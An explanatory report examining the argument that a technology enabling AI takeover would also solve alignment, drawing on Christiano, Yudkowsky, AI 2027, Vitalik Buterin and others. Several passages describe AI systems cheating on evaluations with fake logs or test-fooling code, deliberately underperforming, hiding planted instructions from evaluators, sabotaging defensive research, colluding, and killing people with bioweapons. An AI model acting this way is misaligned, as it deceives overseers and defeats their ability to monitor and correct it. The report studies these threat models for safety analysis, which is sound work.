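# The argument that a dangerous AI capability would also solve alignment

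## What the argument says and what it would have to show

Many accounts of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depend on a technology that does not yet fully exist. A common reply is that the same technology would also make AI safe. For example, one worry is that AI systems could conspire against people because each can read the other's code and so trust its promises. The reply is that people could then read the code too, and would keep only the systems they could trust. Any world in which the worry could come true would therefore seem to have the means to prevent it.

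This report uses *shared-technology argument* for the claim that people can dismiss a threat from AI because the technology the threat requires would also make AI safe. It calls that technology the *enabling technology*. The argument has no standard name or founding paper. It appears in forum exchanges, in disputes about particular takeover scenarios and in a law paper by Peter Salib on AI self-improvement.

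One published example concerns nanotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, often describes an AI that builds microscopic machines and overpowers humanity with them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), replies that by the time AI systems can do this, other AI systems will either kill people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development. The first possibility offers no reassurance. The second is close to the shared-technology argument, because it implies that AI systems good enough to help people prepare would come before any that could build the weapon.

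### The basic terms

*Alignment* has several definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so in practice most research aims at making AI *behave* as intended. The difference between values and behaviour matters here because a system with hidden aims may behave well until it no longer needs to.

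The word also covers projects that conflict with each other. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three ideals: that AI reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not worsen harmful social trends, and that very capable AI does not pursue outcomes people would reject. For example, reducing a chatbot's false statements makes it more reliable, but researchers worried about AI takeover may object to this work because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. The shared-technology argument mostly comes up in debates about takeover, so alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and *solving* it means being able to do so reliably for very capable systems.

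A *threat model* describes who could cause harm, by what steps and with what abilities. Jha and colleagues sort threat models by the source of the harm. Some harms come from incompetence, as when predictive policing software learns biased patterns from its data. Others come from misdirected competence, as when a powerful system pursues the wrong thing well. The shared-technology argument applies only to harms from competence, because only those depend on the AI having a valuable ability, and one can then ask what else that ability could be used for.

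A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine what the model outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, but having the weights gives them little understanding of how it works. *Interpretability* methods use a model's internal states to work out what it computes or aims at. Some developers now use these methods to supplement their alignment tests, though Singapore AISI considers it unclear how much the methods add to simpler techniques.

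*Verification* means establishing that a system has a stated property, by proof, inspection or test. *Formal verification* does this with a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification. Singapore AISI follows an engineering sequence in which people specify the behaviour they want, check that it is what they need, build the system, and then verify that it meets the specification. A verification tool can therefore check only properties that someone has managed to specify. Formal methods can prove that AI-written code, or the software that contains an AI, has particular safety properties, but they cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems will behave.

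The *attacker* is the party whose success would be harmful, and the *defender* is the party trying to prevent that success. Either may be a human or an AI. Bengio and colleagues use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given field. When the balance shifts towards defenders, attacks take more resources or achieve less. Someone who makes the shared-technology argument is in effect predicting that a technology will shift the balance so far towards defenders that the attack no longer matters.

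### The steps

Let T stand for the enabling technology and S for a safety measure that would stop the threat. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The threat needs T.
2. T would give defenders S.
3. So whenever the threat is possible, S is available.
4. So people can set the threat aside.

On a strict reading, if the threat needs T, T always brings S, and S always stops the threat, then the threat can never succeed. This is probably why the argument can feel decisive in conversation. The problem is the word "available". The threat is possible if an attacker somewhere has T, but defenders are safe only if S is in place and working where and when the attack comes. The four steps don't show that the first condition leads to the second.

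In computer security, the technology already exists. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic launched a programme built around Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the abilities that make such models dangerous in the wrong hands as "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software". Here T is skill at finding flaws and S is repaired software. Repairing software does not align an AI, but the inference has the same form, and the programme makes its four hidden premises easy to see.

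For the argument to hold, defenders must have T. Anthropic kept the model from general release and gave it to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but another developer could have decided differently. If the attacker is an AI that has worked out T itself, there may be nobody to give T to the defenders.

Defenders must also have the capability early enough to use it before attackers do. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, describes the project's aim as finding and patching software flaws before hackers get the model. Anthropic expects that defending the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities are likely to advance substantially within months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a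 proposal to halt the most advanced AI development, argues more generally that even when a technology favours defence in the long run, offensive uses may outpace defence at first.

Having T early is still of little use unless defenders can turn it into S. In software security, they have to fix a flaw after finding it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and the flaw now has a patch. Anthropic held back the details of many other flaws until a fix was in place. Turning T into S may be harder for alignment. A tool that proves what a program will do helps only people who can state precisely what they want it to do, and nobody has written such a statement for an AI with broad abilities.

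The last premise, that defenders do use T for safety, is the easiest to overlook because it isn't technical. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) says that AI safety "will not be solved on its own", even though it classes safety and alignment as AI capabilities, a view that seems to support the shared-technology argument. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* gives a reason to doubt the premise. AI companies already employ many people who could work on alignment but assign only a small percentage of them to it, and they may well divide the labour of capable AI systems in the same way. According to *Alignment is not all you need*, competitive pressure to deploy first could also prevent an existing solution from being implemented properly.

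### Three conclusions that people confuse

Even if all four premises look plausible, readers can easily conclude more than the argument supports, because "we need not worry about this" can mean quite different things.

The argument can mean that the threat is impossible, which requires that T bring S in every case and that S work every time, with no defender too late or too careless. It can also mean that the threat is less likely than it first looked, because defenders will often have S. This second claim is much easier to support, though a less likely threat may still deserve a great deal of work. It is roughly Anthropic's position. Anthropic offers the defensive value of its model as a "reason for optimism" and warns in the same document that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

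It can also mean that this particular scenario is unlikely because a simpler one will come first. In replying about nanotechnology, Christiano raises the possibility that people will already have given AI systems control of armed robots, in which case an AI would not need microscopic machines. Christiano's essay still opens by agreeing with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. If the simpler scenario does not need T, we learn nothing about it by showing that T brings S, and the total risk may be as high as before.

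### Two meanings of "solves alignment"

People who make the argument often say that the enabling technology "would solve alignment". They may mean only that it would block the threat under discussion, or that it would solve the general problem of making very capable AI systems pursue what people intend. For example, a tool that detected every hidden message between AI systems would block any plot that depended on such messages. It would not change what the systems were trying to achieve, and an AI able to act alone would not need to send messages.

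*What is it to solve the alignment problem* makes a related distinction between having safe access to some specific, minimal AI capability, which people might then use to make the situation safer, and having "more fully solved the whole problem". Even the fuller goal does not require confidence that the methods would work for the most intelligent systems that physics allows.

Either meaning can support a sound argument. If the aim is to set aside one threat, T only has to block that threat, but the conclusion covers only that threat. If the aim is to show that AI will be safe once T exists, T has to provide the general solution, which is far harder to establish. It is a mistake to defend step 2 with the narrow claim, for example that a code reader would catch this particular plot, and then conclude at step 4 that there is no need to worry about AI in general.

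The general solution would also leave some problems unsolved. An AI that reliably does what its user intends would also help a user who intends harm. According to the proposal for an *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, other problems of uncertain difficulty would need attention even if people could solve alignment quickly.

### The arithmetic

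Probabilities make it easier to see how much the argument achieves. For harm by one particular route:

P(harm) = P(T) × P(no S given T) × P(harm given T and no S)

The formula follows from the argument's assumptions that the threat needs T and that S stops the threat. Harm by this route can therefore happen only when T exists and S is missing. The probability of that case is the product of the first two terms.

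Multiplying steps in this way has a precedent. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI broke the path to catastrophe into enabling steps, assigned each a probability and multiplied them to get a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that T has a 0.5 chance of being developed, that defenders would then lack S with probability 0.8, and that harm would follow in that case with probability 0.4. The risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. Now suppose the shared-technology argument persuades us that defenders would probably have S, so the probability that they lack it drops to 0.2. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. This fourfold reduction is substantial, but a 4% chance of catastrophe is still too high to dismiss. We could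 dismiss the threat only if the probability that defenders lack S were close to zero. At 0.01, for example, the risk would be 0.002.

The fourfold cut looks optimistic for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that S works perfectly. If harm still had a 0.1 chance of happening with S in place, the lower figure would rise by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 to 0.08, while the higher figure would rise only to 0.17. Second, the last term may not stay fixed. If defenders lack S even though T exists, the reason may be haste or neglect, and people who neglect one safeguard have often neglected others. If this raised the last term from 0.4 to 0.7, the original 0.04 would become 0.07.

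The middle term also depends on the four hidden premises. Defenders have S only if they have T, have it in time, can use it for S and do use it. The chance that they have S is therefore the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones. Multiplying them can give too low an estimate. Someone reluctant to give any step more than 0.8 will get at most about 0.41 for the whole chain, however good the case for each step. The steps may also support one another, since defenders who get T early have more time to learn how to use it. Still, a dismissal requires high confidence in every premise. With each premise at 0.95, defenders lack S about 19% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, each premise would need a probability of about 0.9975.

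## The view that dangerous capabilities bring safety with them

Splitting the argument into four premises and multiplying their probabilities makes it look weak. People who find it persuasive usually expect the premises to be true or false together. Some think that the threat and the defence both depend on solving the same problem. Others expect weak versions of a dangerous capability to appear well before strong ones, or AI to have changed the world a great deal before anyone can build the most dangerous technologies.

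### One unsolved problem behind both sides

The argument applies to the worry that AI systems might conspire with each other. To do so, they would need a reliable way to check each other's real aims, and nobody has one yet. If interpretability research produced one, the systems could trust each other, but they could no longer hide their aims from people, who could use the same method.

How much defenders would gain depends on how far the breakthrough goes. Holden Karnofsky distinguishes several levels in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes. With "basic mind-reading", people could tell whether a system's internal beliefs contradict its statements, or whether it has an aim nobody intended. That would warn them early, but they might struggle to correct the fault, because further training could produce a system that merely looks safe on the inside. With "advanced mind-reading",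 they could trace how an unwanted aim arose and adjust the system in small steps until they had verified that the aim was gone. Karnofsky gives the basic level around a 50/50 chance if AI that transforms the economy is less than a decade away, and a higher chance if it is several decades away.

If the plotters need only the basic level, their plot becomes possible at a time when people can detect bad aims but may not be able to remove them. Detecting the aims might well stop the plot without solving alignment.

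A shared bottleneck holds back both dangerous capabilities and alignment until someone solves it, but solving it may not be enough to achieve both. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* agrees that there is little hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI without some "science of artificial minds", but argues that such a science would probably make AI more powerful long before it let people solve alignment. Dismissing the threat requires assuming instead that little work on alignment would remain once the shared problem was solved.

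The argument also assumes that defenders learn of the solution. This matters in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, the leading company's AI secretly gives its own goals to its successor, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a forum thread about a critique by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, Lifland says the AI systems would have to stop people from discovering the method the systems use to evaluate alignment. He thinks a superintelligent AI could probably do this, but that having to hide a solution to interpretability for a long time could significantly constrain systems only somewhat better than humans.

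The link between the two sides is therefore real but loose. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, the interviewer asks whether alignment would be hard for AI systems if it is hard for people, and Lifland sees "some correlation". In the scenario, the AI deliberately underperforms to gain time to align its successor. Peter Salib uses the same link in a law paper to argue about how likely dangerous self-improvement is. A correlation can support a claim about likelihood, but dismissing the threat would require the two difficulties to be almost the same.

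### Weak versions come first

Defenders may not need a breakthrough that helps both sides if they can see the danger coming. Systems that can deceive a layperson for an hour will probably appear before one that can deceive an expert for a year, and people can study the earlier systems.

Google DeepMind builds this expectation into its planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Developers can then test their safety methods on each generation of systems, discover which assumptions fail as capabilities improve, and prepare for the next few scales of system while leaving much more powerful ones for later. Shah and colleagues say this approach would fail if AI went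 in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, because developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

The assumption limits how large the steps are, but not how quickly they come. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI will automate research and so produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Defenders could then encounter every intermediate version of a dangerous capability but have little time to learn from each. Part of the proposed answer is to hand more of the safety work to AI.

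Christiano expects the weaker versions to be visible because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that this training selects against the systems Yudkowsky often imagines, which conceal their abilities until they can strike. People will therefore have seen AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machines. Christiano also expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments on earlier systems, even if they must succeed on the first try once a failure would be catastrophic.

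Some sceptics of AI takeover apply the same reasoning to coordination. In many takeover stories, AI systems with different goals cooperate so well that they act as a single agent. The sceptics reply that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. Today's systems cannot reliably combine their goals into those of one agent, and later ones will presumably get better at it gradually. People would see power concentrating in groups of AI systems and could pull back if the harms became too great. On this view, when people hand over control of the world, AI systems will coordinate only modestly better than humans do. Whoever is in charge later would have to deal with flawless coordination, and would have more intelligence available to do so.

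This reply is good against a scenario in which perfect coordination appears overnight, but weaker against one in which coordination improves for several years and nobody stops it. AI systems do not need perfect coordination to overpower people, and gradual improvement can still make their coordination good enough. People can also notice a harm without managing to reverse it, as the history of climate change illustrates.

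Yudkowsky presses this last point in Kokotajlo's thread, asking where the AI is that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. A mild form of harmful influence arrived without the matching defence. One case with comparatively low stakes is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a visible threat to their own power. But Christiano, who expects gradual progress, does not count on a good response either. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he warns that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe every year. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it.

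People can also draw the wrong lesson from weak systems. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) describes increasingly serious ways for an AI to cheat on its evaluations. It might flatter the evaluators, write code that fools their tests, create false logs, or take over the server where they would look for errors. If people catch and penalise a minor case, training may produce a system that stops cheating or one that cheats only when nobody is likely to notice, and Christiano considers it unclear which would happen. People may well not see a steady progression from minor to serious cheating, because a system that understands how they will respond has no reason to try half-measures. Christiano still thinks experiments will probably give clear evidence of these problems in advance if they are real.

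The argument from gradual arrival assumes that defenders can examine the weaker systems, that those systems resemble the dangerous ones in the ways that matter, and that defenders have enough time between generations to build safeguards based on what they learn.

### A world that AI has already changed

In his reply about nanotechnology, Christiano also argues that many slightly weaker AI systems would already be at work by the time a decisive weapon is possible. According to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky's story instead describes what would happen if someone were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and then failed to align it. If the weaker systems were aligned, they could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For example, if they had already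 fixed most of the flaws in the world's software, a hostile AI would gain much less from being good at hacking.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a more recent version of this hope, in which developers first build human-level AI agents they can trust and then direct them to solve the remaining alignment problems.

However, Christiano allows in his reply that earlier AI systems may already have killed people by simpler means, and he does not say which outcome is likelier. If they had, Yudkowsky's story would be wrong only in placing the catastrophe too late.

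In the 2023 talk, Christiano describes what he considers the single most likely route to catastrophe, which requires no exotic technology. In this scenario, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades, and would fight any war. Few humans understand the most important domains, so AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano thinks that if all these systems came to want to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. The same is true in his optimistic futures, but people in those futures hand over this much only once they have good reason to believe that the systems would not try.

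This weakens the reassurance considerably. By the time nanotechnology is possible, AI may have given people better defences, but people may also have given AI control of the things they would need to defend themselves. The argument works only if defenders get the better defences before they are at the mercy of the AI systems they rely on. They could have little time, since *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* estimates that AI may go from being involved only in research to controlling everything, including armed robots, in less than a year.

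### A check on scenarios

The shared-technology argument works better as a test of whether a scenario is consistent. If a scenario gives an attacker some technology, that technology exists in the scenario's world, and the author has to work out what everyone else does with it. An author who leaves this out is assuming that nobody else has the technology or that nobody else uses it. Either assumption may be reasonable, since the attacker might have kept the technology secret, gained a long lead or bought up its rivals. But the author has to state the assumption and defend it, because the outcome may depend on it.

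*My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025) applies this test to the scenario's darker ending, in which an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Vitalik objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

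Vitalik puts rough numbers on the biological defences. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If the effects are independent, together they cut transmission by

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, one person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others, so cutting transmission eighteenfold would bring even measles to about the point where it stops spreading. Vitalik estimates that transmission would be cut by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and at the lower end measles would still spread. Someone designing a weapon could also aim for something more infectious. The calculation therefore does not show that people would be safe. Vitalik claims only that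 the clean victory in the scenario becomes unlikely, and that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, largely accepts this correction and can imagine "a messy war" instead of the clean strike, explaining that the authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. But if the company and the government had come to trust a deceptive superintelligence, the situation would still look grim for humanity, and the AI would still probably win.

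Kokotajlo also explains why others lack the defences. In the darker ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading company's AI can obstruct those who try. Even an aligned rival might lose if it were six months behind. Abram Demski, another participant in the thread, adds that the defensive technologies would have to come from the same allied AI systems that plan the takeover, and these could fail to deliver them or deliver poor versions. Tom Davidson answers that this might expose the systems. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that staff could agree on what such an omission meant. Davidson concedes that the company probably would not make the effort.

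*AI 2027* depicts one company clearly ahead, but in the 2026 interview Lifland says he now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely. In such a race, rival AI systems could help watch for rogue ones, which would improve defenders' access to the technology. This would help less if every company's AI were misaligned. Lifland tentatively thinks misaligned systems could probably cooperate with each other, depending on how similar their goals were.

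Equal access would not guarantee that defenders could match attackers either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it is overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one new technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. It doesn't estimate how often this would happen, but a single such technology would refute the general form of the shared-technology argument.

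Vitalik is most confident that defenders will eventually win in computer security. When only attackers have a superintelligent bug finder, they will find many flaws. Once such tools are widely available, developers can run them before releasing their software and leave attackers little to find. Vitalik makes an exception for flaws that arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to describe. Such flaws may matter little for keeping an intruder out of a critical computer, but they matter a great deal for alignment, which has no precise specification.

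Vitalik also states conditions for the defences to work. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. The case is stronger the later powerful AI arrives. Vitalik therefore still favours slowing down superintelligence and continuing alignment work, and wants defensive technology spread widely, because defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead.

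## The view that the capability sits with the wrong party

Vitalik's defences work only if people, or AI systems on their side, hold the technology. In many takeover stories, the ability that could solve alignment exists only inside a misaligned AI. People who reject the shared-technology argument on this ground can agree that the ability would make AI safe if used for that purpose, but they object that people don't have it. A burglar who can open any lock probably knows how to make better ones, but this doesn't help a householder unless the burglar chooses to help.

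### Knowing what people want and caring about it

The objection depends on a distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. An AI cares about an outcome, in this sense, if it keeps steering towards it and changes its plans when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the chess program Stockfish as an example in *The Problem* (2025), its introduction to extinction risk. Stockfish pursues a win relentlessly without any human-like desire to win.

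In early thought experiments about wish-granting machines, the machine often failed to understand the wish. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until it reaches the outcome its user has specified. As a precaution, the device has a button that users can press if they regret the result, and it avoids any future in which the button is pressed. A burning beam then falls on the user before they can reach the button, so the device meets its specification without understanding what the user meant.

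Critics objected that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would not badly misunderstand what people want. Richard Loosemore considered an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a machine that misunderstood people so badly would also misunderstand much else, including which end of a weapon to point at its enemy, and would never become powerful. Another critic argued that if an AI doesn't know that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone", it is too stupid to be a threat, and if it does know, its programmers can tell it to make paperclips in the way they mean.

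This is an early form of the shared-technology argument. The critics held that a dangerous AI would have both general intelligence, which is the enabling technology, and a correct understanding of instructions, which is the safety measure.

Rob Bensinger answered in 2013 that "the genie knows, but doesn't care", a phrase that became a standard reply. A superintelligent AI might understand its makers' wishes better than they do, but its goals come from a much simpler system that the makers had to build first, without the finished AI's help. Nor can they tell the simple system to adopt good values once it is clever enough, because it needs a criterion for recognising good values, and the makers have to supply that in advance. Bensinger accepted that programmers might find a way to make an AI care about what they really intend. But finding it would amount to solving alignment, so the solution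 would not come automatically with intelligence.

Loosemore argued in a later paper that such an AI would be incoherent. It would know that fallible people had written its goal, and it would hear the people it was supposed to please begging it to stop, yet it would treat its own conclusion as beyond error. Loosemore called this assumption the "doctrine of logical infallibility". A reply in the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* denies that Yudkowsky assumes this. According to the reply, the AI would understand from the protests that its programmers now saw its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. On this account the AI has made no factual error, so better reasoning would not change its behaviour.

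Bensinger and Yudkowsky both use feedback to explain why an AI might learn to understand people without coming to care about their wishes. A false belief leads an AI to make wrong predictions, so training can correct it, but a bad goal may produce good behaviour in every situation people check, so nothing corrects it. MIRI compares this to human tastes. Evolution gave people a liking for sweet and fatty food, which was once a reliable guide to good nutrition. Many people still want junk food even though they now know it is bad for them.

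The critics' case is stronger now than in 2013, when Bensinger was discussing an AI whose programmers write its goals by hand while it still understands very little. Developers can now start with a language model that already understands ordinary instructions and train it to follow them as people intend. The critics' proposal to tell the AI to do what its makers mean is therefore no longer absurd.

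In its 2025 account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the main difficulty is giving a superintelligent AI any chosen goal at all. Developers don't know how to do this, so MIRI says they are a long way from causing a disaster through a badly worded wish. An AI can answer an ethics test as its developers hope without having human values. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions, which it didn't reveal during evaluations. The experiment shows that a model can pass tests while hiding an aim. Because the researchers planted the instructions deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a hidden aim by accident.

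Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that developers have "very little ability to make these AIs care about good things". In May 2026, Yudkowsky repeated the distinction in a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), writing, "Understanding is not the problem".

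### Using a system before anyone can trust it

Critics call the shared-technology argument circular because people must be able to trust the AI before they can safely use the ability that was supposed to provide that trust. Designers could ask an AI with such understanding to monitor its own alignment and warn them of any fault, but an AI that does not share their aim may have no reason to do this well, however able it is.

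In 2024 Chris Leong asked on a forum, *Can we get an AI to "do our alignment homework for us"?* One respondent accepted that any AI smart enough to be truly dangerous could "trivially" do the homework, in the sense that it would be intelligent enough to solve the problem. The respondent thought it much less clear whether people could safely use such an AI if they had built it before the homework was done.

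Another participant objected to the word "trivially", because AI systems might acquire abilities in an unfortunate order. For instance, they could become vastly superhuman at persuasion before reaching human level at safety research. They might then take over the world and have to employ human researchers to do alignment work for them. The first participant conceded that "trivially" was too strong but still thought the claim overwhelmingly likely.

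Leong's thread also contains a modest example of people failing to get good work from a system that is capable of it. One contributor notes that promising a language model a $200 tip made it more likely to write correct code, so the model could write better code than it usually did. Nothing suggests that it was holding back to protect a goal of its own, so we can learn little about deception from this example.

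Whether the circularity is real depends on the order in which AI systems reach certain levels of capability. A further answer in the alignment homework thread describes a "bucket chain" in which one AI aligns a more capable one, which aligns the next, and so on. The chain needs a first AI that is capable enough to start it and that people can already align. We can put this more exactly with three levels:

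- U is the lowest capability at which an AI could do the alignment work that people need.
- A is the highest capability at which people can already align an AI without such help.
- D is the lowest capability at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe.

If U is no higher than A, people can trust the first helper, and the chain can start. If U is above A but below D, they cannot trust the helper, but they can survive its failures and try again. The circularity is a serious problem only if U is above A and at least as high as D, because people would then need help from a system that is both untrustworthy and dangerous. Real capabilities do not lie on a single scale, as the persuasion example shows, so an AI could be above D in one skill and below U in another. The contributor who proposed the bucket chain expects the first suitable AI to be hard to align but still thinks the attempt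 is worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Soares think U is very high. *Resources for Chapter 11*, in the online supplement to their book, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions the chapter answers. They answer that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment, and that an AI that surpassed humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to trust. Optimists put U lower. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which expresses hope for trustworthy agents at about human level, says the book's wider case is not completely false but cannot justify Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. Nobody has measured any of the three levels, and the answer also depends on how much alignment work people need from the first helper.

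### The first critical try

In his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that people could not recover from trusting the wrong system. On this view, alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they would not survive a failure on that try to learn from it.

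Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to write such a textbook, but its readers would have to decide whether to follow it without knowing which chapters were deliberately wrong.

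The claim is especially damaging to the shared-technology argument when only a dangerous system could supply the technology. Suppose that a method for verifying an AI's goals is too difficult for people and for every AI below D to discover. To get the method, people must first run an AI that could kill them if it were misaligned, so they take the risk before they have the tool that was supposed to remove it. This problem does not arise if people or a weaker AI can discover the method.

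*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the same gap as one between "Before" and "After". The book's supplement, which a commenter reproduces under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to choosing a co-worker called Bob as dictator of a country. If people first made Bob the mock dictator of a town, he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still deny him the job, so his good behaviour would reveal little about how he would use an army.

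The supplement applies this reasoning to tools for reading an AI's mind. With a good enough theory of how the AI thinks, researchers could simulate a chance to take over and observe its internal states. But they would still need the theory to judge whether those states matched the ones the AI would enter when the chance was real. A superintelligence, or a successor it built, might also work quite differently inside from the system they had studied.

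An alignment researcher in the same thread replies that Bobs would arrive gradually. People would see many of them, from interns to managers to mayors, and the researcher thinks it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Another participant answers that people's monitoring gets its final test only when an AI can really take over, no matter how many earlier failures they have fixed. Both can be right, because fixing visible failures would improve the monitoring without giving it that test.

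*Irretrievability* makes the same claim using engineering disasters. Engineers made the software on the Viking 1 Mars lander changeable from Earth so that they could correct mistakes. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further corrections. An AI that people rely on to detect or repair misalignment could likewise fail in a way that stops them from repairing it.

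Yudkowsky also parodies the shared-technology argument. An imaginary French official before the Second World War proposes to kidnap a German infant and raise him to answer questions. The official expects the child to tell France how to defeat Germany once he is old enough to predict its behaviour but "still too young to think of lying". He concludes that the balance of power cannot suddenly shift, because improved German capabilities would then help France too. Yudkowsky replies that France gets no second chance if it loses the war, however clever its plan. This is true, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

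Several commenters on *Irretrievability* make a similar objection. One points out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. Another says the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to dangerous ones, and that historical analogies cannot settle it. A defender of the essay answers that Yudkowsky explains elsewhere why he expects alignment to be hard, and that the point about having one try is deliberately narrow.

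On that narrow reading, the claim is about the consequences of failure. It means people would need more confidence before relying on a tool from a dangerous AI, but it doesn't show how likely the tool is to work. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* briefly goes further, saying that listeners need not accept exact predictions of disaster, only expect that things will not go well on the first critical try. Someone who expects knowledge from weaker systems to carry over well can accept that there is only one such try without expecting it to go badly.

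### Getting the ability without trusting its owner

The best reply to the circularity charge is that people can sometimes benefit from an ability without trusting the system that has it. Readers of Bensinger's 2013 argument debated this point. One held that an AI that people could trust to explain how to build a safe AI would already be safe. Another answered that people would not need to trust the explanation if they could check it.

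Checking is most reliable when a task has only one right answer and an easy test. If a misaligned AI finds the prime factors of a large number, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime. Every number has only one set of prime factors, so the AI cannot choose an answer that serves some other purpose.

Some useful safety work comes close to this. If an AI reports a software flaw and programmers can reproduce it, the flaw is real whatever the AI's motives, and the programmers can fix it themselves. Formal verification has the same advantage because a faulty proof fails the machine's check no matter who wrote it. But the AI might report some flaws and keep others for its own use, and checking each report would not reveal the omissions.

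Designs are harder to check because many different designs can pass the same test, and the AI can choose among them. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky compares people in this position to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not know why cold air would come out, because the machine uses physical laws they had not discovered. Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world from later AI systems and simple enough for people to check before using it. The example shows that inspection can fail, but not that it always will. People can check many proofs that they could not have found, and they might be able to check some contributions to alignment in the same way.

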